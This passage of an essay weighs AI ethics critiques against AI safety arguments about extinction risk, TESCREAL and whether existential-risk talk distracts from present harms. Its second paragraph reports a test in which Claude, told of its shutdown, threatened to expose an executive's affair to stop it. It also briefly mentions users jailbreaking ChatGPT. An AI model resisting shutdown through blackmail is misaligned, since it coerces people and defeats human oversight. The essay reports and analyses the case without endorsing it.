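The proof is even weaker evidence for Häggström's third premise, about goals. Claude helped Alpöge find the proof he wanted, and nothing in the episode suggests that it had any other goal. But good behaviour on a mathematics problem is little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when its goals conflicted with ours.

Max Tegmark described an experiment on Sanders's panel that gives more direct evidence. Researchers at Anthropic told their AI, Claude, that it would be shut down at five o'clock. Claude found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and wrote to him threatening to tell his wife and colleagues unless he called off the shutdown. Tegmark said this confirmed an almost twenty-year-old prediction that an AI with any goal will try to stay switched on. Bender thought that Anthropic had been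 doing "interactive fiction" with Claude, and that Claude had produced a series of words matching that story.

Bender's description is a useful reminder that the researchers built the situation. A staged test can't show how often an AI would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, and a model trained on many stories about machines that refuse to die may be continuing one. But this explains why the behaviour might occur and gives no reason to expect that it won't. If the system has a working email account, the executive receives the threat even if the model is only continuing a story.

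The length of the Riemann proof raises another problem of control. In the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a group of mathematicians objected that no human being could reasonably claim to understand such a document or take responsibility for it. They also doubted that any mathematician could confirm it with full certainty. A few hours later, the Lean community published its certification, which answers the doubt about correctness but not the objection about understanding. People can trust 17 million lines that nobody has read because independent programs have checked them. We have nothing like Lean for most other things we might ask of an AI, such as a business plan or a military assessment, so we would have to rely much more on the system's good intentions.

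Experts have reached no consensus on how likely loss of control is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the security association ASIS, found that some consider it implausible while others think it likely enough to matter. It also found that loss of control becomes more likely if an AI's goals conflict with those of its developers or users. Maréchal, the guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, was therefore wrong to claim an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the idea is "cuckoo".

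### Does the work contain anything of value?

The second objection depends a good deal on the first, because work aimed only at an imaginary danger would be worth little. But the objection also requires that AI safety research have no other use, which is hard to believe.

Häggström gives an example from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already learned to get around its restrictions and make it produce racist slurs or explain how to cook methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people who want less racist AI and people who are afraid of being killed by it faced the same problem, because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems. A method that reliably made chatbots follow their rules would help both groups. Bristow and colleagues likewise expect progress in either field to be progress in the other.

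*The AI Con* suggests why Bender might not be impressed. Most of the harms she and Hanna describe come from systems that did less than promised. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In 2020 an algorithm set British students' exam grades partly from the earlier results of other pupils at their schools. The best remedy for an oversold product is often not to use it, and research that makes it better at following instructions may just help to sell it.

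This rule is sensible for choosing which products to buy or ban, but it works less well for a system that does what its makers promised. A translator that makes no mistakes could still help a police force read everyone's messages, and an AI that can do years of mathematical work in weeks could help whoever controls it in many other ways. Bender and Hanna accept that some machine learning is well tested and useful, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans. They say little in the excerpt about AI that is both highly capable and dangerous.

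### Eugenics and the TESCREAL critique

Bristow and colleagues connect the charge that AI safety is rooted in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, with a broader critique by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence back to eugenics through a group of overlapping movements. Torres coined the acronym, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share high hopes for technology, and several look forward to a future in which people have changed or transcended the human body.

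According to Häggström, Torres argues that people in AI safety who now call for a slowdown share intellectual roots with those who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and so will join them once they believe they have solved alignment. Torres also regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and therefore thinks even a perfectly obedient one would be bad.

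Häggström used to find the pairing of these two groups absurd, but he concedes that it has some merit. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the CAIS statement and kept racing to develop AI. Until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was nearly taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day, as Torres observed in a review mentioned by Arc. But they want the ban now, and a regulator can decide whether to impose it without sharing their hopes for the distant future.

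Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of unfairly cutting short a remark by Geoffrey Hinton. They kept his statement that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out his statement that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström also calls much of the paper "grievance archaeology", a search for links to discredited ideas that does not show that the present concern is mistaken.

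This last objection seems to me decisive against the strong version of the charge, and Bender's own writing helps show why. Muldowney and Bender praise the documentary *Ghost in the Machine* for tracing machine learning to statistics, and statistics to eugenics. That history is worth knowing, but AI ethics researchers also use statistics to measure whether a hiring program discriminates, and nobody thinks the method's origins invalidate their results.

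The ancestry would matter if the argument for existential risk relied on a claim that came from eugenics. The most likely such claim is that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and Hanna objected on the podcast to quantifying intelligence at all. Häggström's argument doesn't need such a scale, since his first premise is only about the abilities that would help a machine take over. He also writes that he is smarter than GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others.

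Bender mocked longtermists on the podcast for claiming to speak for "10 to the 58" future people. Häggström's case for taking existential risk seriously does not depend on longtermism. He still accepts the longtermist argument, but he has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public and prefers to stress the danger to people alive today.

Bristow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is a general idea such as justice, and a conception, which is one particular account of it. They argue that the TESCREAL critique applies to one conception of AI safety, which gives artificial general intelligence a grand role in human history, and that people can reject this conception while keeping the general concept of AI safety. They add that even the critics are unsure how many AI developers and researchers hold the TESCREAL ideas,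 and that a field with objectionable origins can develop in a good direction.

### Elites and their motives

Bristow and colleagues quote only one remark from the essay, which is meant to explain why elites worry about extinction. It says that they have little to fear from AI unless it harms everyone. For example, a rich man whom no algorithm will ever refuse a loan or misidentify to the police may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe that would harm him too.

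This plausibly explains why some people find the subject gripping. Bender offered a related explanation for Sanders, who she thought had fallen for the "siren call" of being the hero who saves humanity. But neither explanation has any bearing on whether the catastrophe could happen. The remark even implies that everyone else would suffer first, which would give poorer people more reason to care about the risk, if it is real. Bristow and colleagues also note that the worry isn't confined to elites, since people on the left and the right, and in many demographic groups, take uncontrollable AI seriously.

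Häggström makes the same kind of argument against people in AI ethics. He suggests that many of them see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble with a risk that would kill everyone alike. He also thinks that those who keep opening their talks with a joke about the Terminator films may come to believe the joke. He labels all this as speculation, and it is no better as evidence than Bender's remark, since explaining why the other side is wrong is useful only after somebody has shown that it is wrong.

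The more serious question about elites is whether their fears draw attention and money away from people AI is already harming, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume, as both sets of explanations do, that there are two sides. They list many questions on which people disagree, including whether generative AI is a step change, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether those companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone could answer yes to all three and fit neither stereotype. They also name groups that the usual story leaves out, such as security professionals, open-source developers, people in the majority world, and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

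Adding just the accelerationists complicates the division between ethics and safety. Häggström points out that people have proposed all three ways of pairing two groups against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued on the same side because both doubted the existential risk. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety united against accelerationism, since both want caution. Bender, like Torres, groups safety with accelerationism. She said on the podcast that neither the effective altruists nor their opponents in the technology industry represent "the vast majority of people on the planet".

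The mathematicians' statement on the Riemann hypothesis falls outside these pairings. Its signatories describe AI programs as new "instruments of power" in science and fear the companies that control them. Like Bender, they want democratic oversight, but their reason is that the technology works.

Sanders is another awkward case. Hanna was frustrated that he kept mentioning data centres and workers' jobs and then returned to the subject of extinction. Maréchal, who had admired his recent event with union leaders, could not understand what had changed. His views may not have changed, since he may think that AI companies are a threat to workers now and could become a threat to everyone later.

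## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In August 2023, a month after the essay on the "schism", Alex Hanna and Bender argued in *Scientific American* that attention to existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. Their opinion article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", appeared in the February 2024 print issue under a blunter title, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

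Hanna and Bender first list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as present harms. They then cite discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care; hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English; and wage theft through management software. They repeat two charges from the reply to the pause letter, data theft and the exploitation of workers, and add that employers lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct AI output.

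Hanna and Bender accuse corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They ask policymakers to rely on solid scholarship, including social science, about how AI affects people and what happens when institutions hand authority to automated systems. They don't propose a particular law, so the article is less clear about what regulators should do than about which experts they should listen to.

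The argument needs four premises, though Hanna and Bender don't set them out this way:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

The first two are hard to deny. The fourth is obvious to anyone who thinks, as Hanna and Bender do, that the existential risk is a fantasy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) supports it without assuming this, on the grounds that if we won't do the hard work of dealing with present risks, we can't be confident of dealing with future ones. This is a good reason to start on present harms now, although experience with biased software may not help much with a system that hides its goals.

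The third premise is the easiest for researchers to test. Even if the danger of extinction is imaginary, worrying about it takes no attention away from victims of wrongful arrest unless the people worrying would otherwise have been thinking about those victims.

### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström describes two ways attention to AI's problems might work. If the total is fixed, any attention AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. But interest in AI safety could instead make people care more about AI's effects in general, so that the total grows and AI ethics may get more attention than before.

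Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. Then an open letter appears, and extinction gets half the coverage.

| Invented example | All articles | Extinction | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| After, with a fixed pool | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After, with a growing pool | 200 | 100 | 100 |

If the total number of articles grows from 100 to 200 while the share about present harms falls from 80% to 50%, present harms get 20 more articles than before. If the total grows only to 160, they get the same number as before. Someone who complains about the lost share and someone who points to the extra articles can both be right.

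But a comparison of before and after can also mislead. Suppose that without any letter, the release of ChatGPT would have pushed the total to 200 articles, and extinction would have kept its 20% share. Present harms would then have had 160 articles, so even after rising from 80 to 100, they would have 60 fewer than without the letter.

Share and amount are easy to confuse in counts of research papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics, and Silva and Oduro argue that its rise has shifted political attention away from harms that affect the public. But the total number of papers nearly tripled over the same years, from 6,946 to 20,160, and the number at the three ethics conferences in the collection rose from 138 to 459. These conferences'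 share of all the papers also rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%. One of the three did not take place in 2020, but leaving it out barely changes the result.

However, little of the growth in safety research addressed the concerns of AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none is mainly about it. This is partly because of how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They had a language model assign each paper to a single category, and they counted research on discrimination as ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore rarely count as safety, even if safety researchers wrote it.

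### After the open letters

Häggström thinks nobody has settled which way the effect goes, and cites two early attempts to find out. The first is by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side. In December 2023 he looked at what had happened to AI ethics since the open letters of that spring.

Most of what he found suggested that present harms were not losing attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Google searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations he checked had held steady or risen. Using a statistical model, he even estimated that talk of extinction had increased searches for Bender, although those searches were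 slightly lower after the letters than in the months before. The clearest sign that extinction was displacing present harms was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction.

These figures make a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, but they can't show how much support it would have had without the letters. ChatGPT was drawing people to every question about AI at the time. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have shown up by December. Grunewald acknowledged that each piece of his evidence was weak.

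### Experiments on readers

The second attempt is an experiment Daniel Friedrich ran in 2023 as a four-week project for an AI governance course. He surveyed 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those who began with safety were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it. Beginning with bias had no clear effect on views of safety. Friedrich called the two causes "memetic allies, rather than rivals", meaning that each helps the other spread. But his respondents were students, and in such a small sample, one significant result among several measures could well be due to chance.

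Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the same idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about either existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

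The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought were more likely than extinction.

One result from the second study supports Hanna and Bender. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third study, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judging by the published p-value, that result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. Reading five headlines about extinction therefore probably distracts people only slightly, if at all.

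Still, a participant using a rating scale can give every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi judged the distraction argument on the ratings. An experiment like this also cannot detect whether editors run a story about extinction in place of one about wage theft, because the researchers chose what everyone read.

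In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open how such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

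### Companies and governments

The idea of a fixed pool of resources is more realistic inside a company, where somebody has to approve a budget. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson wrote in July 2023 that the major AI companies were "purportedly" investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models.

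This is the sort of evidence the distraction argument needs, but it isn't enough. A company might cut its trust and safety team to save money, and would then have cut it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. To show that the cut paid for work on extinction, we would need to know what the company had otherwise planned to do with the money, and companies seldom publish that. Lazar and Nelson wanted AI safety to study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself, but they did not conclude that the field should shrink.

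In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Nelson said that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow AI safety to technical questions about future systems, while the American government kept a broad definition that same autumn. Talk of extinction was in the news in both countries, so it can't by itself determine what a government does.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument as philosophers. They reconstruct it from press articles as a claim about four effects of the talk about existential risk:

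- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

For each of the four effects, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They find little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. We would expect the opposite if fear of extinction had driven his decisions.

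The Newsom example is a good one, but it concerns one governor in one month. For broader trends, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald, so their paper adds little independent evidence. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper also argues that companies would be foolish to distract people with talk of extinction, because alarmed politicians would regulate them more. But a company might welcome rules that apply only to systems nobody has built. Swoboda and colleagues admit that such rules are possible but see no sign that politicians prefer them.

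They also concede that there may be "some" distraction, because the two concerns can call for different work. Someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, but someone worried about losing control of AI may think that useless.

The companies' own safety policies are a better place to look for distraction than public opinion. Silva and Oduro discuss the frameworks leading developers use to specify which dangers would make them hold back a model. These concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, include no trigger for racial discrimination. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, but they show governments these frameworks as evidence of their caution. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "safety" means only future catastrophes, companies can talk about safety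 while resisting effective regulation. The distraction would then come from how companies use the word, and researchers who fear extinction would have as much reason as Bender to object.

### Can the same rules help with both?

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both helped to collect signatures for the CAIS statement, answer the distraction argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* by saying that present and future harms have common causes. One cause, as Scott Alexander had also pointed out, is that developers cannot reliably control their systems. In their example, an American health system used an algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. The other cause is that companies compete to release products quickly and rarely have to answer for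 the results.

They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for making AI safe and studying its effects on society. If they are right, a regulator who spends a year setting up audits is working on both present harms and the risk of extinction.

Audits are Brauner and Chan's strongest example, since an inspector with access to a company's AI systems could check them for both racial bias and attempts to escape human control. But inspectors find only what the rules require them to look for, and rules modelled on the companies' frameworks would leave out the health algorithm. Their other main example fits their first cause less well. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud using AI risk profiles, and pushed them into poverty. A more reliable program might have accused fewer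 innocent people, but those families also needed a way to challenge the accusation and an official who had to answer them.

The bitterness of the argument is a little puzzling, given the shared causes. People who campaign for more nurses don't usually call a campaign for cleaner hospitals a distraction. They might if they thought the other campaigners were cranks who gained influence with every interview. This probably explains part of the quarrel. Bender and Hanna object to who advises governments at least as much as to how much time each subject gets, and no survey of the public's worries could answer the objection about advisers.

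Häggström notes that the demands to step aside come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that people in AI safety almost never complain to him about AI ethicists' work. This doesn't show that AI ethics is in the wrong. In the invented example, only one side loses any of its share, and the side that gains has no reason to complain.

Some people in AI safety have also given their critics reason to be suspicious. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it changes the subject instead of answering the question about surveillance.

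Talk of extinction may also be poor strategy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction may enlarge the pool less than the growing-pool model suggests, and people who want public support for strict AI regulation have a practical reason to talk about the harms AI is doing now.
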